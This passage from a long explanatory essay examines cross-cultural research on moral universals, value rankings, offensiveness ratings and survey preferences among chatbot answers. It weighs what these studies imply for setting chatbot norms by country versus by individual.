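Curry and his coauthors could record only whether a society approved of something, not how strongly or what happened when two kinds of conduct conflicted. They had the impression that societies ranked the same values differently. Some seemed to put family before the wider group while others did the reverse, and some demanded revenge where others preferred to keep the peace.

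*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) found much more agreement. It compared how people in dozens of countries, many of them teachers and students, rated the importance of ten broad values. Three values ranked near the top almost everywhere: benevolence (caring for the people close to you), self-direction (thinking and choosing for yourself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Power, tradition and stimulation ranked near the bottom. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or higher with the ranking for all samples combined.

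These two findings are compatible because Schwartz and Bardi's value categories are broad. Loyalty to a brother and loyalty to a friend both count as benevolence, so a society that puts brothers first and one that puts friends first could give benevolence the same score.

A correlation of 0.80 also allows differences that would matter to a chatbot's users. A society could rank tradition fourth instead of ninth, keep the other nine values in the same order, and still have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the shared list. People there might well want different advice about marriage or religious duty. Even two societies with identical rankings could differ in how much tradition they would give up for a little more self-direction, and many requests for advice depend on such trade-offs.

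Schwartz and Bardi used data from Singapore and the United States to show that a group's ranking of values is hard to interpret without comparing it to the ranking most groups share. If Singaporeans put benevolence first, that does almost nothing to distinguish Singapore, because most other people do too. The same caution applies to the finding that Germans and Americans both put accuracy and safety at the top of their wishes for AI. Nearly every public may do so, in which case the finding would be little help in identifying what either country particularly wants.

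### The same case in many countries

Studies can test whether people agree about cases by giving everyone the same case. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) did this with an online game about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. Players chose which of two groups the car should spare. The groups differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally, among other things. The game collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

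Worldwide, players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones. Players' age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to any of the nine preferences and reversed none.

Countries differed in how strong the preferences were. Awad and his coauthors grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their choices, which produced three clusters:

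- The Western cluster takes in North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker than elsewhere, as was its preference for people of high status.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some places with French influence. It favored the young, women and the physically fit more strongly than the others did, and humans over pets less strongly.

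Only the preferences for sparing people who cross legally and for sparing pedestrians over passengers were about equally strong in all three clusters of countries. The researchers formed the clusters from standardized scores, which compare each country with the average country. A low Eastern score for sparing the young therefore means that players there favored the young less than average. It does not mean that they preferred to spare the old. Players from collectivist countries also showed a weaker preference for the young, which Awad and his coauthors link to the respect these cultures give older people.

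The players had chosen to take part, so they don't represent their countries. They also had to pick one of the two groups and could not ask the car to ignore age or status, so they may have looked more willing to rank lives than they were. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this format made people appear to favor unequal treatment. When they revised it, people mostly wanted cars to treat human lives equally. If they are right, the strong worldwide preference for the young is partly a product of the question, even though millions of people shared it. Even a very popular preference need not become a rule. Germany's official guidelines for automated driving had already ruled out distinctions by age in 2017.

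A later study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), analyzed 70,000 people's answers to three versions of an older dilemma, in which a runaway railcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In Switch, a man can divert the car onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Loop is the same except that the side track leads back to the five, so the car stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, the man has to push someone off a bridge into the car's path.

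On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. This is among the clearest universals found in moral psychology. But the level of acceptance varied a good deal, especially for Footbridge. Since the average there was close to half, majorities in some countries almost certainly thought the man should push while majorities in others thought he should not, even though every country ranked the three cases the same way.

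Awad and colleagues found that people accepted the sacrifice more often in countries where it is easier to make new friends and leave old ones. They suggest that endorsing a killing makes a person look untrustworthy, which does that person more harm where friends are hard to replace. The correlation was fairly strong, between 0.56 and 0.67 depending on the dilemma, but it does not show that this explanation is correct. The participants were also not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who gave demographic details, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were under 32.

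### Deference as a test

Respect for superiors is the best test of whether universals carry over to AI, because it is one of the seven universals, yet people could easily disagree about whether a chatbot should defer. In the ethnographies, it included obeying people higher in a hierarchy, honoring parents and elders, and using the proper forms of address. All 133 observations were favorable. A company might conclude that its chatbot should be deferential.

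Making a chatbot deferential would first require deciding whether it should defer to its user, the user's parents or boss, the company that made it, or the government of the country where it is used. These will often want different things. A chatbot could also be blunt itself while advising its users to respect their elders. The ethnographies describe what people owe others in their own community, and they don't indicate where a machine would stand in the hierarchy.

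The company would also have to decide when deference should give way. A nurse might ask the chatbot for help writing a complaint about a senior doctor who ignores hygiene rules. Some people would want it to draft a firm but polite letter, while others would want it to suggest that she speak to the doctor privately first. Both groups may believe in respecting superiors. The theory of morality as cooperation cannot settle the matter. Curry and colleagues allow that disobeying a boss is good when it serves a larger form of cooperation, such as reporting a crime, but someone still has to judge which form of cooperation is larger.

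This kind of disagreement can arise within a single tradition. The philosopher David Wong, who also commented on the 2019 study, notes that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, also believed that sons should respect their fathers, but he held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict.

People can also disagree about what is fair. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on the study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the money by work done, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. If two business partners with the same disagreement asked a chatbot for a fair split, it would disappoint one of them whichever rule it used.

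Some moral universals inherently produce disagreement. If everyone thinks people should favor their own group, people on opposite sides of a border will want a chatbot to favor opposite sides. That shared principle doesn't help a company with customers in both countries, and may make its position worse. The list also contains items that few companies would adopt. It includes taking revenge for an injury as a form of reciprocity, and avenging a dead relative as a way of helping family.

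### Norms for AI that the universals support

The universals are more useful as a guide to what a chatbot should take into account. Approval of helping family is common enough that a chatbot should treat a duty to relatives as a real reason for acting, not as an obstacle to what the user wants. It should be able to address a grandparent or a village elder respectfully when it drafts a letter. It should refuse to help someone rob a neighbor, although the codebook's prohibition on theft extended only to "your group at least" and is no help in judging whether copying a film is wrong. The Moral Machine results support putting human life ahead of animals in an emergency. The high rank of self-direction gives some support for having a chatbot leave people to form their own opinions.

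If the chatbot followed these norms with the woman who has the job offer, it would take her grandmother's needs seriously, speak of her father with respect and leave the decision to her. The norms don't determine whether it should recommend going if she asks. Her father might also object to the chatbot leaving the decision to her, and he could appeal to respect for parents, an equally well-supported norm.

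This research offers little support for several of the norms that people most often want from AI. Curry and colleagues did not test honesty, and they name truth-telling among the moral subjects that their theory has yet to explain. Even if people value honesty everywhere, evidence that they want it from chatbots has to come from surveys about chatbots. Protection from harm was not on the list of seven either. Bloom thinks that hitting someone is wrong everywhere, while Curry and his coauthors reply that this depends on whether the blow is an attack, a punishment or self-defense. The closest the list comes to privacy is respect for people's homes and personal space, which the codebook files under property, and this does not settle whether a chatbot may reuse what someone told it last month.

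## The case that preferences follow cultural value regions

People in two countries can hold the same values and still rank them differently. Some researchers think these differences are lasting, and that countries with a shared religious and political history tend to rank values similarly. On this view, people in Jordan and Sweden should want different chatbots, because they disagree about how much God, authority, personal freedom and security matter. Jordanians might find the chatbot Swedes prefer disrespectful, while Swedes might find the Jordanians' choice preachy.

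Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, the political scientists behind the best-known version of this view, argue that economic development changes values in fairly predictable ways, but that a country's heritage still influences its values after it has become rich. If they are right, a company can't count on economic growth to make its users' values alike.

### Two dimensions from ten questions

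The World Values Survey has asked people in scores of countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and other subjects since 1981. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, a method for finding a few scales that summarize the answers to many questions. They calculated each country's average answer to each of ten questions, then looked at which averages rise and fall together. For example, in countries where people say that God is very important to them, people also tend to be very proud of their nationality.

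Factor analysis turns these correlations into scales. The first scale is the weighted combination of answers that captures as much of the variation among countries as possible, and the second captures as much as possible of what is left. Analysts then usually rotate the two scales so that each question belongs mainly to one of them. A question's loading is its correlation with a scale. A loading near 1 or −1 means that the question is almost a substitute for the scale, and a loading near 0 means that the two are unrelated. These are the answers that mark the traditional end of one scale and the survival end of the other:

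| Traditional (against secular-rational) | Survival (against self-expression) |
|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | Economic and physical security come before self-expression and quality of life |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | I am not very happy |
| Abortion is never justifiable | Homosexuality is never justifiable |
| I am very proud of my nationality | I have not signed a petition and would not |
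| People should have more respect for authority | You have to be very careful about trusting people |

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the first scale as measuring how important religious doctrine is in a society. *Exploring the Unknown* added 23 countries to an earlier analysis and found the same two dimensions. It reports that traditional societies also stress ties between parents and children and reject divorce, euthanasia and suicide. The names of the scales are interpretations of answers that tend to occur together. For example, countries with more unhappiness tend to have more disapproval of homosexuality, although the wording of the questions doesn't link the two.

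Each country's scores on the two scales give it a place on a map. These placements come from *This Chart Explains Every Culture In The World*, an unsigned popular account:

| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| **Secular-rational** | Russia, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Moldova | Sweden, Denmark, Switzerland |
| **Traditional** | Morocco, Jordan, Bangladesh | United States, Canada, Ireland |

The countries in each cell share a religious or linguistic heritage: Orthodox, Protestant European, Muslim or English-speaking. Each country's position is relative to the others, so the United States can count as traditional even though many Americans are not religious. The two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation among country averages on the ten questions, but this figure doesn't measure how much people within each country differ.

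### Schwartz's and Hofstede's schemes

Shalom Schwartz's ten values describe individuals, and people in most countries rank them in a similar order. The values fall into four groups: self-enhancement (achievement and power), openness to change (pleasure, stimulation and self-direction), conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). To compare societies, Schwartz uses a separate scheme with three contrasts: whether a society treats people as parts of a group or as independent, whether it favors hierarchy or equality, and whether it encourages people to master the world or to fit into it.

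Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, began with surveys of IBM employees around 1970. His scheme now has six dimensions for scoring countries:

- power distance, or how far people accept unequal power
- uncertainty avoidance, or how uncomfortable they are with ambiguity
- individualism against collectivism
- masculinity against femininity, roughly competition against care and modesty
- long-term against short-term orientation
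- indulgence against restraint

There are so many cultural dimensions that a researcher who compares national preferences with all of them is likely to find a few correlations by chance. A correlation is more convincing if the researcher predicted it.

### What Chinese and American respondents wanted from AI

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, did make predictions in advance, though from a different theory. In psychology, people with an independent model of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and act on them, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier research suggested that European Americans lean toward the independent model, Chinese people lean toward the interdependent one, and African Americans combine both. Ge and colleagues reasoned that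 AI is part of a person's surroundings, so they predicted that European Americans would want to control it, Chinese people would want to connect with it and accept its influence, and African Americans would fall in between.

To check the starting assumption, a pilot study showed 373 people pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows sized to show how strongly each influenced the other, and asked which picture was ideal. Chinese participants wanted the environment to have more influence than either American group did. The two American groups did not differ reliably.

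The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about an imagined future AI that would manage a home, well-being, a team, education, wildlife conservation or a factory. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected to it. They also made nine choices between a more passive and a more active AI, which Ge and colleagues scored 1 or 2 and averaged.

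| Measure | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation between groups (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control, 1–5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection, 1–5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for an active AI, 1–2 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The last column gives eta squared, the share of all variation in the answers that lies between the three groups. A third is a large share for a survey of this kind. The individual choices show how far apart the groups were:

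| Share preferring an AI that… | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

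Given the first row, the agreement in Meta and Stanford's 2023 forum looks less universal. About three-quarters of participants in each of the forum's four countries wanted informational chatbots to give consistent, predictable answers, but none of those countries was in Asia. However, the two questions are not quite the same, because someone could want an AI to adapt to a funeral and a birthday party and still expect the same answer about a medicine every time.

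The results on control are less striking. Chinese participants also wanted control over AI, with an average of 3.72, well above the middle of the scale, and about 95% of the variation on this question lay within the groups. Cultural groups within the United States also differed. On connection, the gap between African Americans and European Americans was more than 40% as large as the gap between European Americans and Chinese participants, a difference that a single default for the United States would not reflect.

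The study's samples were small and differed in more than culture. The Chinese group was 70% male, compared with 46% for the European American group, and was almost nine years younger on average. The cultural differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. They acknowledge that unmeasured differences could still explain the results, and that stated preferences may not match how people use AI. None of the study's scenarios involved a general-purpose chatbot.

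The proposed explanation has weaker support than the differences. Ge and colleagues measured ideas about the self and the environment only in the pilot, which had different participants, so they cannot show that the people with the most interdependent outlook were the ones who wanted to connect with AI. Different experiences with technology, or different associations with the word "AI", could produce the same pattern.

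### Offensive language in 21 countries

People's judgments of offensive language also bear on what a company's chatbot should avoid saying. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments in English. They grouped the countries into eight regions, such as Latin America, Western Europe and the Sinosphere (China and several of its neighbors). Each participant rated about 40 comments on a five-point scale and then filled in a questionnaire about moral concerns.

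Ratings differed reliably in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Participants from the Arab and Latin American countries gave the highest average ratings, at 1.19 and 1.13, and those from the Sinosphere and Oceania gave the lowest, at 0.80. The differences remained after adjusting for age, gender and social status. When Davani and colleagues gave half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language, the regional differences in that half were smaller but still present.

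These differences between averages are small compared with differences between people. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. Knowing where someone lived would therefore have helped very little in predicting how they would rate a given comment.

Countries within the same region also differed widely. China's average was below 0.6, far lower than any other country's, and lowered the figure for the whole Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues suggest that this might reflect Chinese norms of language or just the particular participants, more than two-thirds of whom were between 30 and 50. The main regional results held without China.

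Ratings were higher in countries that score high on Hofstede's dimensions of uncertainty avoidance, individualism, femininity and short-term orientation, but had no reliable link to power distance or indulgence. Davani and colleagues also tested cultural similarity to the United States, which is among the most individualist countries in Hofstede's scheme. Ratings tended to be lower in countries more like the United States, though this link was reliable only when China was excluded. Individualism therefore predicts that Americans take more offense than most, while similarity to the United States predicts that they take less. With only 21 countries in the data, neither pattern is a safe basis for policy.

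The questionnaire was more informative. It measured six moral concerns: care, equality, proportional reward, authority, loyalty and purity. Two of them helped explain the regional differences. Care is concern about emotional and physical harm to others, and purity is concern about bodily and spiritual contamination. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity.

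A country's average level of care had a larger estimated effect, 0.27 points, but with so few countries Davani and colleagues could not rule out an effect of zero. The evidence linking care to taking more offense is therefore much firmer for individuals than for countries. Even among individuals, the pattern reversed in the Sinosphere, where people who scored higher on care gave lower ratings, again because of the Chinese data.

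*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), published a few months later, analyzed the same data and lends the regional view more support. It compared grouping participants by region with grouping them by moral profile. In most regions, people agreed with one another more than with outsiders, and the regions were generally more distinct than the moral groups. Agreement within regions was still low, with none scoring above 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

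Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups, such as Christians, Muslims, gay people or transgender people. This fits the view that cultures differ mainly on religion and sexuality, but the examples that divided the regions most don't follow the cultural map. One comment asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law". Majorities found it offensive in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions, but not in Western Europe, Oceania, the Sinosphere or sub-Saharan Africa. Most people would expect sub-Saharan Africa to side with the Arab countries on religion and homosexuality rather than with Western Europe.

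Such examples are weak evidence, because a region's rating of a comment could come from just three people. If every rating were a coin toss, eight regions would still split four against four on more than a quarter of comments. People can also find the same comment offensive for opposite reasons. An Egyptian might object that the comment treats God's law as open to debate, while a Canadian might object that it compares same-sex marriage to theft.

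Davani and colleagues caution against turning their results into policy. They write that moderation rules should not necessarily differ for a group just because it calls more comments offensive. The participants had to be fluent in English, and the comments came from English-language debates, so the study probably missed many insults that matter locally.

### Attitudes in larger sets of countries

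Studies that cover more countries mostly measure attitudes toward AI. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, Sai Wang's 2025 study of 20 countries found that men, younger people and the better educated had more positive views of AI, and that national culture played a secondary role. A 2023 study by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues linked the same three traits to trust in AI, but found that people's views of safeguards, benefits and risks explained more of that trust. These findings are only indirect evidence against the regional view, because culture could have little effect on enthusiasm for AI but a large effect on the norms people want it to follow.

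In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 people per country about their fears of AI in particular jobs. They asked which human traits people considered necessary for jobs such as judge or doctor, and how far AI could have those traits. People were more afraid where they saw a larger mismatch, which helped to predict differences between countries. Culture could then affect fear of AI through beliefs about a specific job. For example, people who think a judge needs compassion and a machine cannot have any would fear an AI judge wherever they live.

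The ranking of countries by fear of AI doesn't match their cultural value regions. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* reports that average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. The three most fearful countries have little in common in religion or history, while Saudi Arabia and Turkey, both mainly Muslim, are at opposite ends of the ranking. China and Japan were both among the least fearful, as a regional theory would predict.

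People in different cultural regions can also interpret a shared goal the same way. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the Global AI Dialogues, a project in Nigeria, Germany and Japan that is separate from the Collective Intelligence Project's series. Participants broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took accessibility to concern the quality of the AI's output, while German and Japanese participants took it to mean personalization.

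### Why a pattern among countries may not hold for people

Many of these results compare country averages, and a pattern among averages can disappear or reverse among individuals. In this invented example, three people in each of three countries rate from 0 to 10 how important religion is to them and how much they want a chatbot to defer to authority. The first number in each pair is the religion rating and the second is the deference rating.

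| Country | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 7 | 4, 4 | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |
| B | 2, 8 | 5, 5 | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |
| C | 3, 9 | 6, 6 | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

The country averages fall exactly on a rising line, with people in more religious countries wanting more deference on average. A factor analysis of these averages would put both questions on one scale, which a researcher might call "traditional". But within every country, the most religious person wants the least deference, and across all nine people the correlation between the two answers is −0.8.

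A company that saw only the averages might make its chatbot more deferential to users who mention going to church or mosque, and it would be wrong about every one of them. Statisticians call this mistake of inferring individual patterns from group averages the ecological fallacy. The averages would still describe the countries correctly. People in C do, on average, want slightly more deference than people in A, so a small difference in country defaults might be justified.

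Education may be related to attitudes toward AI differently across countries than across individuals. *WEIRD institutions and consumers perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries* found that people in more educated countries were less willing to trust AI on average. Wang found that more educated individuals had more positive attitudes toward it. The two studies cover different countries and ask about different things, so they don't prove that the relationship reverses, but both could easily be right. Schooling might make a person more comfortable with AI, while other features of highly educated countries, such as wealth or a critical press, might make everyone there more skeptical.

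The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions can still be useful for AI, but the fallacy means that researchers have to test them on individuals before a company uses them to predict what a particular user wants. The Community Alignment dataset, which records people's choices among chatbot answers, makes such a test possible. Comparisons of country averages are also less reliable if people in different countries use rating scales differently.

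### What the view predicts

Inglehart and Welzel did not write about chatbots, but their ten questions suggest which contested topics should divide countries, and how. The two dimensions lead to different predictions for religion and for homosexuality:

| Position, with an example | Religion | Homosexuality |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival (Jordan) | Treat doctrine with respect, perhaps as a source of answers | Avoid approval |
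| Traditional and self-expression (United States) | Treat doctrine with respect | Treat as acceptable |
| Secular-rational and survival (Russia) | Treat as one opinion among others | Avoid approval |
| Secular-rational and self-expression (Sweden) | Treat as one opinion among others | Treat as acceptable |

If preferences follow cultural value regions, Russians should on average side with Swedes on religion and with Jordanians on homosexuality. This prediction is demanding because a simple split between the West and everyone else would put Russia with Jordan on both issues. Large minorities in each country could still disagree.

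The predictions for government authority are less clear. Respect for authority is part of the traditional scale, while unwillingness to sign petitions is part of the survival scale. Jordanians, who lean toward both traditional and survival values, should want a chatbot to be careful about criticizing leaders, and Swedes, who lean toward neither, should want it to speak freely. For Americans and Russians, the two scales give opposite predictions, so almost any result could seem to fit.

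Everyday requests should divide countries much less. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet or a recipe wants it to work, whatever their religious beliefs. Of PRISM's 1,500 participants, only five asked for an AI model that follows tradition and one asked for respect toward elders, though few participants came from Africa, Asia or South America.

Ge and colleagues' results suggest that culture could still affect how people want AI to help with everyday tasks. A Chinese user might welcome a cooking assistant that remembers her mother's illness and suggests a soup without being asked, while a European American user might find that intrusive. If so, countries should differ more on warmth and initiative than on accuracy, and neighboring countries should differ from the rest in similar ways.

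PRISM provides only weak evidence that preferences follow cultural value regions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people from Nordic countries were 19 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to ask for a model that adapts to the user or situation. People from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for careful, evidence-based judgment. Inglehart and Welzel place both groups in Protestant Europe, but each stood out for a different request. Men were 12.5 points less likely than women to ask for a helpful, friendly model, a gap comparable to some of the regional ones. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran these comparisons to generate hypotheses, and they ran so many that some differences probably arose by chance.

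## The case that people differ more within countries than between them

Two neighbors in Ohio can disagree about chatbots as sharply as an Ohioan and a Jordanian. This is consistent with the view that preferences follow cultural regions, because that view is about national averages. But a company serves individuals, and if most disagreement is among people in the same country, knowing where a user lives won't help it much to predict what she wants.

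### Calculating the between-country share

The between-country share measures how much of the variation in people's answers comes from differences between country averages. It is the variance of the country averages divided by the variance of everyone's answers, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The share ranges from 0%, if every country had the same average, to 100%, if everyone within each country gave the same answer but countries differed.

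Meta and Stanford's 2023 forum offers a simple example. After deliberation, Chang and colleagues found that 81.7% of participants in Brazil, 74.6% in Spain, 61.0% in Germany and 54.4% in the United States thought AI has a positive impact. Giving each country equal weight, the calculation has four steps:

1. The average of the four percentages is 67.9%.
2. The countries are 13.8, 6.7, 6.9 and 13.5 points away from that average. The mean of the squared distances is 0.0116, with the percentages written as proportions.
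3. For a yes-or-no answer, the total variance is the proportion saying yes multiplied by the proportion not saying yes, or 0.679 × 0.321 = 0.218.
4. Dividing 0.0116 by 0.218 gives 0.053, or about 5%.

The highest and lowest countries are 27 points apart, yet about 95% of the variation is within countries. That statement is about an attitude, but the same calculation works for behavior norms:

| Statement or proposal, after deliberation | Highest country | Lowest country | Between-country share |
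|---|---|---|---|
| Use online activity to personalize (permission not mentioned) | Brazil, 65.0% | Germany, 32.1% | 6.6% |
| Draw perspectives from the country where the chatbot was made | Brazil, 77.4% | Spain, 47.9% | 5.4% |
| AI has a positive impact | Brazil, 81.7% | United States, 54.4% | 5.3% |
| Use online activity to personalize, with the user's permission | Brazil, 83.2% | Germany, 58.4% | 4.6% |
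| Let users interact in any legal way they like, informed or not | Brazil, 63.7% | United States, 41.8% | 2.7% |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can read and delete them | Spain, 87.8% | United States, 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | Brazil, 63.4% | United States, 51.7% | 0.8% |
| Favor consistent, predictable answers in chatbots meant for information | Brazil and United States, 75.8% | Spain, 74.8% | 0.0% |

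With nearly 400 people per country, chance would typically produce a share of about 0.2% even if the four publics agreed exactly. The last row is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the first five are well above what chance would produce.

Some of the gap between Brazil and Germany may reflect age. The Brazilians in the forum were 38.7 years old on average and the Germans 51.6, and younger people may be more relaxed about personal data in both countries. If so, the gap would still matter to a company choosing a default for each country, but it would be wrong to expect a 25-year-old in Munich to share the views of the average German.

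### Why the share is nearly always small

These numbers look like strong support for the view that people differ mainly within countries. But for yes-or-no questions, the between-country share is small unless countries are extremely far apart. Take two countries of equal weight whose average support is 50%. The between-country share is then the square of the gap between them:

| Support in the two countries | Gap | Between-country share |
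|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 1% |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 4% |
| 70% and 30% | 40 points | 16% |
| 85% and 15% | 70 points | 49% |

People differ more within countries than between them on almost any question about what a chatbot should do, but the differences between countries can still be too large for a company to ignore. If 85% of people in one country wanted a chatbot to do something and only 15% in another did, most people would call that a deep national disagreement, yet slightly more than half of the variation would still be within the countries.

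The share also depends on which groups a study compares. The forum's countries were all in Europe or the Americas, and adding Saudi Arabia or China might have raised the shares. In Ge and colleagues' study, which included Chinese participants, differences between cultural groups accounted for a third of the variation in how active people wanted AI to be. That is a much larger share than any in the forum, although Ge and colleagues designed the scale around the contrast they expected.

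Random error also makes the between-country share smaller. People misread questions, click in haste or change their minds from one day to the next. All of this counts as variation within countries, but most of it cancels out in a country's average. If half of the within-country variation in the first example came from such errors, differences between countries would make up about 10% of the lasting disagreement instead of 5%.

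Researchers can separate lasting differences between people from random error by questioning each person many times. Davani and colleagues did this in a study of offensive language across 21 countries. Their estimates for individuals, countries and regions imply that location explained roughly 8% of the lasting differences among participants. This is better evidence that people differ mostly within countries than the answers to any single yes-or-no question. Some of the individual differences may still come from how people use a five-point scale, since two people with the same opinion can choose different numbers.

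### A survey of 15,000 people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes the largest study of how people within and between countries choose among chatbot answers. This human survey was designed to test whether the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions also describe what people want from a chatbot.

The researchers began with an exploratory study of about 200 people in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Participants judged ready-made answers to ten prompts and could describe a better one if none suited them. They also wrote the answers they would want to four more prompts. The researchers sorted these answers by the values they expressed, looking for individualism versus collectivism, views on gender roles and marriage, and the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions divided individuals most clearly, so the researchers devoted most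 of the main survey to those dimensions.

For that survey, YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the same five countries, matching each sample to the adult population by age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 prompts that represented everyday uses of a chatbot, including "Who were the Normans?", requests for productivity tips and for help talking to one's mother, and a question about which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each participant saw 20 prompts, chosen at random, with four possible answers to each.

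The researchers used an AI model, Llama 3.3, to write the answers. One was the model's ordinary short reply, called the default. They also asked the model for answers that reflected different values and selected three by hand: one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. They based 42 of the 60 prompts on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. Professional translators put the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, except for a few prompts that did not make sense in other cultures, such as one about an American college entrance exam. In India, half of the participants chose to read in Hindi and half in English.

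Participants picked the answer they liked best. On the first dimension, a secular-rational answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5 and a traditional answer 0. On the second, a self-expression answer scored 1 and a survival answer 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each dimension, leaving out any choices of the default.

In all five countries, the scores peaked once, around "balanced", with many people in each of the four quadrants. One French participant could be traditional and survival-oriented, for example, and another secular and focused on self-expression. The distributions looked much alike, and the paper concludes that the dimensions did not explain variation across countries for these prompts. It contrasts the variety among people with the narrower range of values in AI models' usual answers.

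If people in India and France really want the same mix of values from a chatbot, country defaults based on the cultural map would be useless for everyday requests. The survey had far more participants than the other studies of norms discussed so far, and it asked them to choose between actual answers, which is closer to using a chatbot than rating abstract proposals is. However, the finding that people vary widely within each country and the finding that the countries are alike both need checking.

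### Whether chance could produce the spread

Each person's score came from only a few choices. Participants saw 20 prompts, of which 14 on average concerned the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, that leaves seven for each. Dropping the default reduced this further, because people picked it so often. These are the approximate numbers that remain if people chose the default as often on these prompts as on the others:

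| Country | Choices of the default | Choices left per score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 2.7 |
| Italy | 53% | 3.3 |
| France | 51% | 3.4 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.9 |
| India | 35% | 4.6 |

The even split is an assumption, but it is probably close. The paper also reports an automated judge's accuracy on the same answers, and those figures fit totals of 94 comparisons on one dimension and 87 on the other.

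Scores based on three choices would vary widely even if nobody had any preference. If everyone picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular answers to three prompts, there would be 27 equally likely sequences of choices. Seven of them average exactly 0.5, the "balanced" score, ten fall on the traditional side and ten on the secular side. Scores would therefore peak at "balanced", with about 37% of people on each side.

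If people also chose at random on the other dimension, about 14% would land in each of the four quadrants, and the rest would fall on a dividing line. A chart of these scores would show a single hump around "balanced" and many people in every quadrant, much like the description of the real results. It would also look similar in every country.

Participants were still clearly responding to something in the answers, since they picked the default 61% of the time in the United States, when random choice among four answers would give 25%. But the shape of the distribution is poor evidence that individuals hold different values. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have judged answers on qualities other than the values they were meant to represent. For example, someone who picks the traditional answer about productivity because it is shorter will look slightly more traditional in the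 data.

A reliability figure for these scores would help settle the matter, but the paper does not report one. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Researchers often estimate it by checking how well people's scores on half of the questions predict their scores on the other half. Reliability would probably be low here because the scores are based on few choices. If any two of a person's choices on a dimension had a correlation of 0.2, a score based on three choices would have a reliability of only 0.43.

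The spread of scores could also be used to test whether people differ in what they consistently choose. If everyone made their three choices at random, the scores would have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.24. If the real scores spread out much more than that, people's consistent choices must differ.

The Community Alignment dataset, which the same paper introduces, could provide a better test. It contains 233,319 comparisons, collected separately from the survey, by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to check whether a person's choices are consistent. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also see how often people in the same country disagree about identical answers. They would first have to label those answers by the values they express. The annotators were also less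 typical of their countries than the survey's participants, since they tended to be highly educated and needed some English.

### Whether the countries are really alike

Random error affects the comparison between countries less. With 3,000 people in each, even a difference of 0.02 between two countries' average scores would be unlikely to arise by chance. But if people's choices depended little on their values, real national differences would appear much smaller than they are.

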